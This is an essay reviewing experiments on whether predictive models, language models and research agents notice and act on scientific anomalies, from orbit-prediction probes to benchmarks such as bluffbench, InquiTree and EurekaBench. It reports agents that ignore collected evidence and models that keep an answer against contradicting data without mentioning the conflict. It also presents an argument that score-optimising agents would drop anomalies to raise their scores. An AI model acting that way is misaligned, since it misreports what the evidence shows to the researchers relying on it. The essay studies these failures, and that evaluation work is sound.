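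### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

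Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen during training.

To find out what the network had learned, they looked at how it generalised from a few examples. Many rules fit a small set of examples, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these rules over others. The inductive-bias probe works as follows:

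1. The researchers specify the world model they are testing for. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies in it.
2. They make up 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer is a simple function of that state.
3. They train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. They give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record the answers.
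5. For each pair of orbits, they measure how similar the copies' answers are.
6. They repeat this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly, and compare the results.

If the network relied on the Newtonian state, it would give similar answers for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle.

The idea is easier to see in a simpler test, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. A network that keeps track of the position should therefore treat the two sequences alike in any new task that depends only on position. Vafa and colleagues use two scores:

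respecting state = average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs in different states

Here m(x) is a copy's answer for the sequence x, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A network needs to both respect state and distinguish between states, because one that always gave the same answer would do the first perfectly and the second not at all. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, five types of network scored between 0.48 and 0.78 for respecting state on the line, although all five always predicted legal moves.

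The orbit network did poorly on its version of the probe. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, and three did not depend on distance. When the predictions came from an oracle, the same search found the correct law every time.

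One objection is that a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so the network could not have learned everything the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They also gave it two correct answers from each orbit before asking for the rest. The new network still did poorly, and its force formula was wrong again.

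Results from the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep enough information about the board to predict the next move and lose some of the rest. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This selective loss resembles an attentional set, since the training task determined which information the networks kept.

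The missing law of force matters most when somebody has to judge an anomaly's significance. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They used Newton's law to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, and found Neptune close to that position. A network that predicted orbits accurately could also have detected that Uranus was off course, but without a law of force it could not have made the calculation that led to Neptune.

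Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can only test for a world model that somebody has specified. A network could fail the test and still have learned another useful representation that nobody thought to look for.

### The same problem with less of the past

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so before training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances this inaccurately can hardly learn a law that depends on them.

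Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use and measured how accurately they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Variation in force they could read | Variation in the ellipse's shape they could read |
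|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With two, it calculated something very close to Newton's force. Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

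The network receives the first two terms, so to predict well it must compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Finding the force inside the network is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the experiment didn't test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

The two studies also measure different things, since a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Liu and colleagues showed that people could read the force from the network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network used the Newtonian state when it learned a new task.

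Liu and colleagues show that a narrow network can learn part of a world model if its designers set it up the right way. But they limited its memory to two positions because they already knew Newton's law, and they looked for force because they knew it mattered. Networks with longer memories predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. This supports the premise that training for accuracy on a narrow task sometimes produces a world model but doesn't reliably do so, which is weaker than the premise the generality claim needs.

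### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

A predictor can also learn something experts don't know without anything in it marking the result as new. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in a journal in 2018) describes a network trained on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. To find out whether the photographs contained signs of heart disease risk, the researchers trained the network to predict several facts about each patient, including some that nobody had thought such a photograph could show.

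The network predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average. Its AUC for smoking was only 0.71.

Predicting a patient's sex has little direct use, because medical records normally include it. The result is interesting because it suggests that men's and women's eyes differ in a way doctors had not recognised. The network had no information about what doctors believed, so its output for sex was just another number, like its output for smoking. People who knew the medical literature saw that the prediction of sex was surprising.

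The researchers also checked whether the result was an artefact. If most of the men had visited one clinic and most of the women another, for example, a network could have learned to recognise the clinics' cameras. Testing it on two separate groups of patients made such an explanation less likely. They also showed that the networks used distinct parts of the anatomy for different predictions, such as the blood vessels or the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But these checks didn't explain why the difference between men and women exists.

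An anomaly detector would probably have missed this, because the surprise was a regularity across a whole set of photographs, none of which needed to be unusual on its own. The researchers found it because they included sex in what the network was trained to predict.

### Setting a predictor against a theory

A surprise requires an expectation. The doctors supplied it for the eye photographs, but in some fields a formal theory can supply it. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) developed a procedure that searches for cases where a predictor's output conflicts with such a theory.

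They applied it to expected utility theory, which economists use to describe how people choose between lotteries. The theory assumes that a person attaches a utility u to each sum of money and picks the lottery with the higher average utility. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais thought of two choices that would cause trouble for it:

- $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
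- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Some people take the certain $1 million in the first case but the chance of $5 million in the second. If u(x) is the utility of x million dollars, their first choice implies that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and their second implies that it is smaller. No utility function can satisfy both inequalities, although each choice alone is consistent with the theory.

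Allais found this pair by intuition. Mullainathan and Rambachan replaced the intuition with a predictor:

1. They trained a small neural network on choices that thousands of paid online workers had made between lotteries. It predicts what share of people will choose each lottery.
2. A search program, which they call the falsifier, proposes a few pairs of lotteries along with the network's predictions.
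3. A second program looks for the utility function that fits these predictions best.
4. The falsifier changes the lotteries to make the best possible fit worse.
5. If no increasing utility function can explain the predicted choices, the program reports them as an anomaly.

In symbols, the search solves

max over lotteries [ min over u ( average error of the theory against the predictor ) ]

A second version gradually changes one pair of lotteries, using only changes that don't affect the choice under any utility function. The aim is to find those that change the predictor's output.

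Mullainathan and Rambachan first tried this on a simulated person, whose choices followed a rival theory called prospect theory. This person treats a probability p as if it were

w(p) = 0.726p^0.309 / [0.726p^0.309 + (1 − p)^0.309]

and multiplies each sum of money by this weight instead of its probability. One anomaly that the search found looks like this:

| Choice | Lottery 0 | Its value to the person | Lottery 1 | Its value to the person |
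|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | 6.86 | $7.17 for certain | 7.17 |
| B | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 | 6.61 | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 | 6.41 |

From A to B, lottery 0 gets worse and lottery 1 gets better. Anyone who follows expected utility theory and prefers lottery 1 in A must therefore prefer it in B. But the simulated person switches to lottery 0. A guaranteed sum has a weight of 1, whereas the two weights in the improved lottery add up to only 0.84, so losing certainty outweighs the better prize.

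The search then used the network trained on real choices and produced 881 anomalies for lotteries with two possible payoffs. Mullainathan and Rambachan sorted these anomalies into categories themselves.

| Category | What happens | Number | Known before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance violation | People pick a lottery that is worse by any reasonable standard | 753 | Yes |
| Dominated consequence effect | The choice flips when both lotteries get a higher chance of their lowest payoff | 36 | In part |
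| Reverse dominated consequence effect | The choice flips when both get a higher chance of their highest payoff | 20 | No |
| Strict dominance effect | The choice flips towards the lottery that got worse | 72 | No |

The second category includes the common ratio effect, which Allais had also described. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both winning probabilities by four shouldn't change the choice under expected utility theory.

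The first category makes up 85% of the list and may partly reflect carelessness, since some online workers click without reading. The procedure can't detect carelessness because it only checks whether the predicted choices fit the theory.

To see if people made the predicted choices, Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 anomalies, none from the first category, on 1,047 new participants who could win real money. The rate of violations was significantly above zero for 26 of the 30 anomalies involving two-payoff lotteries and 22 of the 30 involving three-payoff lotteries. They consider these rates similar to those for famous anomalies, and the 2025 revision of *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* repeats this comparison.

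But a reversal rate above zero is weak evidence against the theory, because mistakes alone can produce reversals. Suppose somebody always prefers lottery 1 but picks the wrong lottery by mistake 6% of the time. They would show the predicted reversal in 0.94 × 0.06, or about 5.6%, of cases. The average for the three-payoff anomalies was 7.2%, and Mullainathan and Rambachan estimate that an error rate of only about 6% would explain a typical one. Several anomalies would require an error rate of nearly 20%, which makes them better candidates for a real failure of the theory.

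This procedure comes closer to judging significance than an ordinary anomaly detector does. Everything it finds conflicts with expected utility theory, so if people behave that way, the theory needs revision, which makes the datum strategic in Merton's terms. But Mullainathan and Rambachan chose the theory beforehand, and the procedure can't identify results that matter for a different one. It looks for anomalies on purpose, so it doesn't contradict the generality claim, which concerns results that bear on something outside the task.

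### Separating a pattern from noise

Predictors can also help when a dataset contains too many odd results to check. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths studied answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. They wanted to improve a simple theory of these moral judgements by finding where it went wrong.

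The obvious method is to look for the dilemmas where the theory's predictions are furthest from people's answers. In a large dataset, many of these gaps are due to chance. Suppose ten people answer each dilemma and the theory predicts that 60% will choose to swerve. Even if the theory is exactly right, nine or more will swerve in about 5% of dilemmas. Those gaps of at least 30 points would look worse than a real error of 15 points.

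Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths instead compared the theory with a neural network trained on the same data. Such a network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, so much of the random variation averages out. If the network predicts that 60% of people will swerve in a dilemma where nine out of ten did, the difference is probably due to chance. If it predicts 75% where the theory predicts 60%, the theory is probably missing something the network has learned. The researchers could then study those dilemmas and revise the theory. Their improved version added moral principles about differences between the groups at risk, such as age and sex.

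Averaging removes random noise but not systematic artefacts. If a confusing picture misled people in thousands of dilemmas, the network would learn the effect as a regular pattern. A genuine anomaly that occurs only once would also look like noise, so the method would have helped with Shanklin's falling October ozone values but not with a single mouldy plate.

### KEKADA, a program that acted on surprises

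Unlike these systems, KEKADA, a 1980s program by Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon, decided what to study next. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* reports that it could plan a complex series of experiments on problems from the history of science. It was not a trained predictor, since Kulkarni and Simon wrote its rules by hand.

They based it on Hans Krebs's 1932 discovery of how the liver makes urea, which the historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed in detail. Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit added various substances to slices of liver and measured how much urea formed. When they added ammonia and the amino acid ornithine, they got much more urea than they expected. Ornithine turned out to take part in a cycle of reactions that regenerates it, so a little of it can help produce a lot of urea.

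Kulkarni and Simon (1988), in *The processes of scientific discovery*, wanted a program that would follow a path similar to Krebs's:

1. KEKADA chose a problem and proposed an experiment.
2. It set an expectation for the result, such as a range for the amount of urea.
3. It compared the result with the expectation.
4. If the result fell outside the range, it made explaining the surprise its new task.
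5. It proposed explanations and chose experiments to test them, for example to find out whether related substances had the same effect.

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon argued that the processes of discovery are simply applications of ordinary problem solving. KEKADA supports this for one part of discovery, because a fairly modest set of rules was enough for it to change its plans in response to a surprising result. Some of the rules were about chemistry, and others would apply to experiments in any field.

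But Kulkarni and Simon already knew what Krebs had found and which clues had mattered. KEKADA's success shows that rules drawn from the history of a discovery can be enough to reproduce it, but it is little evidence of how the program would do on an open problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Gerd Graßhoff investigated the same discovery independently, and he and a colleague proposed a rival account and judged KEKADA rather negatively.

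The surprise also concerned the problem KEKADA was already working on, so KEKADA didn't have to recognise a result that mattered to another field. In Yaqub's classification, the discovery is Mertonian, like Goodyear's rubber, because an unexpected result helped solve the original problem.

### What the machines did and what people did

The experiments divide the four steps of recognition between machines and people in different ways.

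| System | Steps the machine performed | Steps left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit predictors | None in these tests, though an accurate predictor could register a planet off its path | Artefacts, significance and follow-up |
| Eye photographs | None, though the network supplied the surprising result | All four |
| Lottery anomalies | Registered conflicts with one theory, and so judged their significance for that theory | Choosing the theory, sorting the anomalies, and testing them on new participants |
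| Moral dilemmas | Helped to register gaps in the theory and to rule out random noise | Ruling out other artefacts, judging what the gaps meant, and revising the theory |
| KEKADA | Registered surprises and planned the follow-up | Supplying the chemistry and the problem |

Narrow systems managed parts of every step, but they judged significance only where people had already chosen the theory or problem. A laboratory could repeat the lottery procedure with other theories if somebody had written each one in a form that a program could test. This would extend the substitution claim to anomalies that bear on any of those theories, but not to anomalies that matter to a theory nobody has formalised or to a practical use. The clear patch on Fleming's plate contradicted no formal theory and was important mainly as a source of medicine.

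## Experiments with language models and research agents

Large language models have information about collapsed lungs, which genes mark which kinds of cell, and how a diamond's price depends on its weight. Experimenters have tested whether such breadth is enough for the models to notice observations that don't fit and act on them. They planted anomalies, much as psychologists did with radiologists. The models often fail, for several reasons.

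### Findings that a narrow task leaves out

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a much more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lungs and heart). Shin gave the models each description three separate times, asking once for all clinically significant findings, once for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and once for a report on the nodule with no mention of anything else. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned the urgent finding.

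| Model | Released | All findings | Detailed work-up | Nodule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The work-up results are the most interesting, because that instruction doesn't forbid anything. A doctor who saw a tension pneumothorax while assessing a nodule would mention it.

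Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the answers. Haiku's scores hardly changed when only the other model judged them, so judging its own answers probably introduced little bias. But the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the work-up test and had the judges read the full answers, the two GPT-4o models mentioned the urgent finding in 19 to 20% of cases, about twice the original figure. Both models completed the work-up itself in about 90% of cases, so they were not simply bad at the task.

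One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. The models could report the finding when given the open instruction, so only the task can explain why they otherwise left it out.

This reply is only partly convincing. Most of the radiologists who missed the breast tumour could not name it when asked afterwards what else they had noticed, but a model that leaves out a pneumothorax may have registered it and treated it as irrelevant to the request. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, reported "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request", so it had evidently registered both the finding and the restriction. Other models may have registered both and kept to the restriction. The experiment therefore measures what models report, which is what matters to a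 researcher who relies on the report, but it provides little evidence of what they register.

Of the three larger models that Shin tested on 24 of the descriptions, only Opus 4.8 usually mentioned the urgent finding. It did so in 83 to 96% of cases under the two narrow instructions, and in 96% when told that safety caveats were forbidden and that including one would count as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5, also from 2025, never mentioned it, but it often used up its reasoning allowance and returned nothing, which left only nine usable comparisons for the work-up. Extra reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a fuller report. Shin suspects that companies differ in how strongly they train models to report dangers when this conflicts with an instruction.

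Answer length also mattered. When Shin asked one narrow question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost none mentioned the urgent finding. When Shin asked three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time. The GPT-4o models never mentioned it, regardless of length.

Shin also placed a yellow star or a faint disc over the lung in chest pictures and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. Neither GPT-4o model ever mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the four models mentioned it in 79 to 96% of cases. But with the open request, GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of pictures that had none, so some of its correct reports may have been lucky guesses.

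### Odd patterns in plots

Yanai and Lercher's gorilla dataset has also been used to test language models informally. In February 2025, the blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* reported giving it to two 2024 models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asking them to examine the data appropriately. Both calculated averages and plotted steps against body mass index, but neither mentioned anything odd about the shape of the plotted data.

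The blogger then uploaded a picture of the plot. ChatGPT replied that the points seemed to form an "artistic pattern" and offered to redraw them. Claude described curves, horizontal bands and gaps, and concluded that the data were probably artificial. It did not name the gorilla, but its conclusion was correct and would have been more useful to a scientist. The trial suggests that a model can write the code for a plot without examining the picture, much as the Claude agents in Anthropic's repeated searches never loaded the DNA that contained the repeats. With only one session for each model, it can't show how often this happens.

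Larger tests come from Posit, a company that makes software for data analysis. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) describes one called bluffbench, in which the experimenters secretly alter a dataset before a model plots it. In one case they reversed the relationship between weight and price in a well-known dataset of diamonds, so that heavier diamonds were cheaper. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, never reported the reversal and instead described the usual rise in price with weight.

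The models could read plots well enough. When the columns had meaningless names such as "x" and "y", GPT-5.2 described the pattern correctly in 100% of cases, Opus 4.5 in 92% and Gemini in 85%. Altman and Couch concluded that the models' expectations about diamonds had overridden what the plots showed. Bruner and Postman's students made a similar mistake with the black three of hearts, but they saw each card for at most a second.

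Newer models have largely overcome this problem. Scores on bluffbench jumped in the spring of 2026, according to Posit. The company then tried a harder version, in which a model altered the data and then received a plot that secretly showed the original relationship. The models had a precise expectation of the plot, and they reliably pointed out that it looked as if nothing had changed.

Posit therefore built bluffbench2, which doesn't depend on a strong expectation. The model does an ordinary analysis and then draws a plot containing a subtle flaw of a kind found in real data, such as readings from a stuck sensor, swapped columns, or missing values filled in along a straight line. The model gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?" In July 2026 the best score was 16%, shared by Claude Fable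 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both released that year.

Posit thinks the models fail to mention flaws because their vision is too weak, not because they are holding back what they see. Its main evidence is that models usually mentioned flaws that the designers had made slightly more obvious. The scoring also supports this, because a model that saw every flaw but mentioned it only when asked would score 50%, so even the best models must have missed most of the flaws after being asked. Habits of analysis also played a part. Some models added a fitted line to the plot without being told to, and were then much less likely to notice the flaw.

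Posit believes human analysts would do better but gives no score for them. A narrow tool could also catch many of these flaws easily. For example, a short program that looks for long runs of identical values would find a stuck sensor without a plot, but someone would first have to think of writing it.

### False results planted in an investigation

Research agents have to notice a strange result and decide what to do with it. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. An agent chooses a question, proposes a study and receives the result from the paper. It can then repeat the study, move to another question or draw a conclusion. Sometimes the game returns a plausible but false result that contradicts the paper. Cui counted the false result as spotted only if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

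The models, all from 2025, were o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cui showed them the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many were right only about half the time. Their rate of spotting false results could be even lower during the game. Cui attributes this to "cognitive tunneling", in which keeping track of a long investigation leaves less capacity for doubting the latest result.

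The agents caught fewer than half of the false results, but they rarely asked to repeat a study whose result was true. Suppose an agent sees 20 false results and 80 true ones, and asks for a repeat after 6 of the false ones and 1 of the true ones. It has caught only 30% of the false results, yet six of its seven requests were justified. An agent that guessed would have asked for repeats at about the same rate for true and false results. The experiment shows that the agents were too trusting, but it does not show that they could not tell true results from false ones.

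The test also lacks a comparison with people. A plausible false result may contain no sign that it is false, so a careful neuroscientist who didn't know the paper might accept it too. Most of the models also scored worse overall on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that remembered findings had helped them. A model that rejects a result because it contradicts a remembered paper would catch a planted error, but it would also be suspicious of a real discovery. The test can't distinguish surprise at an error from surprise at a discovery.

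### Results that agents collected and ignored

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of how agents use the evidence they collect. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a solution to find out which metal ions it contained. The models were GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025).

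The team labelled each step in a sample of the agents' written records as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. It then looked for patterns in how the steps connected.

- In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested.
- In 26%, it changed its mind because evidence contradicted its hypothesis.
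- In 7%, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the tested models. The researchers checked 25 records by hand and agreed with its labels about 96% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

The 68% is the share of records in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. If each record contained ten results and the agent independently ignored each with a probability of one in nine, 69% of records would show the problem. Some ignored results may also have been unimportant. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where an agent can often succeed without thinking about each output. It was 60% in tasks that called for hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is more serious.

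The 26% figure also needs careful interpretation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to abandon it. Ríos-García and colleagues did not label records of human scientists doing the same tasks, so we don't know how much better people would do. The low rate of independent tests is still hard to excuse. Dunbar's biologists changed their explanations mainly after an anomaly had survived further experiments, and an agent that seldom runs such experiments will usually not learn whether an anomaly holds up.

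### Answers that stayed the same when the data changed

An agent can use its general knowledge to give the right answer without using the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, a gene that identifies the endothelial cells lining blood vessels, from a dataset. They then asked an agent which gene identifies these cells. The agent noticed that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but answered PECAM1 anyway, since it was the only option left. The benchmark marked the answer as fully correct.

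Zhang and Li tested this systematically with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question they made altered versions of the data:

1. In one version, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and changed some labels, which left the evidence intact.
2. In another, they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
3. In another, they reversed the evidence, so that the data supported a different answer.

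They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen beforehand. They counted an agent's answer as grounded in the evidence if the agent answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or said the data were insufficient when the evidence was removed, and gave the new answer when the evidence was reversed.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Grounded in the evidence |
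|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Averaged over the three Claude models, 95% of answers were correct, but only 41% were grounded in the evidence. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, only weeks before the study, did worse on grounding than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from 2025. Haiku was not necessarily more careful, because part of its lead came from switching answers once the evidence was gone, without saying that anything was missing.

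When the evidence was gone, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". It was partly due to the question format, because the agents had to choose an option and could rule out the others. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often, and their accuracy on the unaltered data didn't change.

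The agents had no such excuse for resisting reversed evidence, since the data then supported another option. To find out why they did, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, leaving the underlying numbers unchanged. The Claude agents' accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with the data barely changed. They followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

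The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data well, but their prior knowledge of the genes had counted against the data. Suppose an agent begins 95% confident in gene A and 5% in gene B, odds of 19 to 1. It then sees data that favour B by 10 to 1, after allowing for a possibly mislabelled file. The odds still favour A by 19 to 10, so it answers A. If the names are hidden and the agent begins with no preference, the same data leave it about 91% confident in B.

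On this account, keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. A biologist who found a dataset contradicting established facts about PECAM1 would probably suspect the dataset as well. But the biologist would say so, whereas in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions, agents followed it only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

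Eighteen questions on one kind of data are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and hiding the names may have removed other clues. But the effect is large, and bluffbench found the same effect in data on diamonds. Broad knowledge can make an observer less likely to accept a surprising result.

Hiding the names helps an agent notice anomalies, but it does so by removing the knowledge the agent needs to judge their significance. An agent that knows a gene only as a code can see that the gene's activity is unusual, but not what this means for disease or for the theory of how cells develop.

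### Explaining an anomaly that somebody else noticed

In all these experiments the researchers planted something they already understood, such as a known disease, a faulty sensor or a reversed label. A model can recognise these without finding anything new. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can judge the significance of a real puzzle, because it uses observations that challenged experts' understanding and that scientists have only partly explained. But it gives each agent the observation at the start, so it doesn't test whether the agent would have noticed it.

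The agent then runs simulated experiments and proposes a mechanism. The benchmark has 26 problems from six fields. It scores how well the mechanism predicts new measurements and how many of 306 scientific insights it supports, such as why an ice shelf deforms differently under compression and under tension.

| | Prediction | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
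| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Both models date from September 2026. They predicted almost as well as the mechanisms that human scientists had found, but their mechanisms explained much less. This result resembles that of the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, although these agents had broad knowledge and were specifically instructed to look for insights.

The comparison gives people an important advantage, because the human score represents the progress whole fields had made on each problem, and the questions about insights drew partly on that work. Each agent had four hours and could not consult the original papers. Two language models also judged whether each mechanism supported each insight. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the gap in insights, but a lack of time should also have hurt the agents' predictions, which were nearly as good as those of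 the human scientists.

### The argument about a single objective

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, offer a more general reason why agents might waste anomalies. Their argument, first posted in May 2026, comes to this:

1. The aims of an investigation change as scientists learn more.
2. Developers usually give an AI system one fixed measure of success.
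3. An unexpected result often shows that this measure, or an assumption behind it, needs to change.
4. A system that only tries to improve its score gains nothing by questioning the measure.
5. Conclusion: the system is likely to discard the anomaly as a failure or as noise.

One example is the search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions in batteries. Suppose an agent is scored on how closely its simulations match experiments, and one material does much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation. The agent could raise its average score by dropping the material. A scientist might ask what the simulation had left out, such as resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains, and learn something that applied to every other material.

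The risk is real, but whether the argument's conclusion holds depends on the system's objective. AutoDiscovery's only measure is surprise, and KEKADA had a rule for following up surprises. The argument is most convincing for systems whose score is unrelated to learning.

Bisht and colleagues support their argument partly with the finding that agents ignored evidence in 68% of records, but the study that reported it did not compare agents with different objectives. Two of that study's authors also co-wrote the paper making the argument, so the two papers are not independent. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models could extend known results in a simulated investigation but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Shin's experiment comes closer to testing the argument, because it changed the task but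 kept the description of the scan the same. However, it changed only an instruction, not what the models had learned to pursue.

### Whether prompts, a second model or training can help

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. Asking for all significant findings brought Shin's models back to about 100%. Altman and Couch asked models to write a note describing only what was visible in a plot before interpreting it, which raised accuracy to 92% on invented data about familiar subjects, such as test scores and hours of study. The note made no difference with well-known datasets such as the diamonds data, where the models' expectations were presumably stronger. Instructions can't help much if the model can't see the flaw, as seems to be the case in bluffbench2.

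A second model can check the first one's work. Shin gave 24 narrow reports from GPT-4o mini, along with the original descriptions, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the urgent findings, and Sonnet recovered all of them. In 24 other cases with no urgent findings, Sonnet raised three false alarms. In those three, it objected to matters such as the recommended follow-up for the nodule but did not invent an urgent finding.

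The critic probably succeeded more because of its instruction than because it was a different model. Sonnet itself mentioned the urgent finding in only 48% of cases when asked for a work-up of the nodule. If 10 of 1,000 reports left out something urgent, a critic with these rates would flag all 10, but it would also flag about 120 that did not, so only about one alert in 13 would be useful. That may be acceptable in a hospital, but a laboratory with thousands of results a day would need another way to sort them.

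A critic is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds. Shin counted an omission as repaired if the critic mentioned the finding, whether or not the first model accepted it. Altman and Couch instead had a separate copy of the model describe each plot while ignoring the labels, then gave the description to the main model. The copy usually described the pattern correctly, but the main model questioned or ignored the description and reported the expected pattern. Dividing noticing and interpreting between two systems, as the substitution claim proposes, failed here because the main model did not rely on the copy's description.

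Critics may also share the mistakes of the models they check. In Zhang and Li's study, language models that judged the agents' work against the original answers nearly always scored a run that followed the reversed data below one that ignored it. When asked to grade whether each answer followed from the data, the judges ranked the run that followed the reversed data higher more than 70% of the time.

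Using models from different companies may increase the variety of ideas only modestly. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on recent papers in materials science and biology. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science, and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

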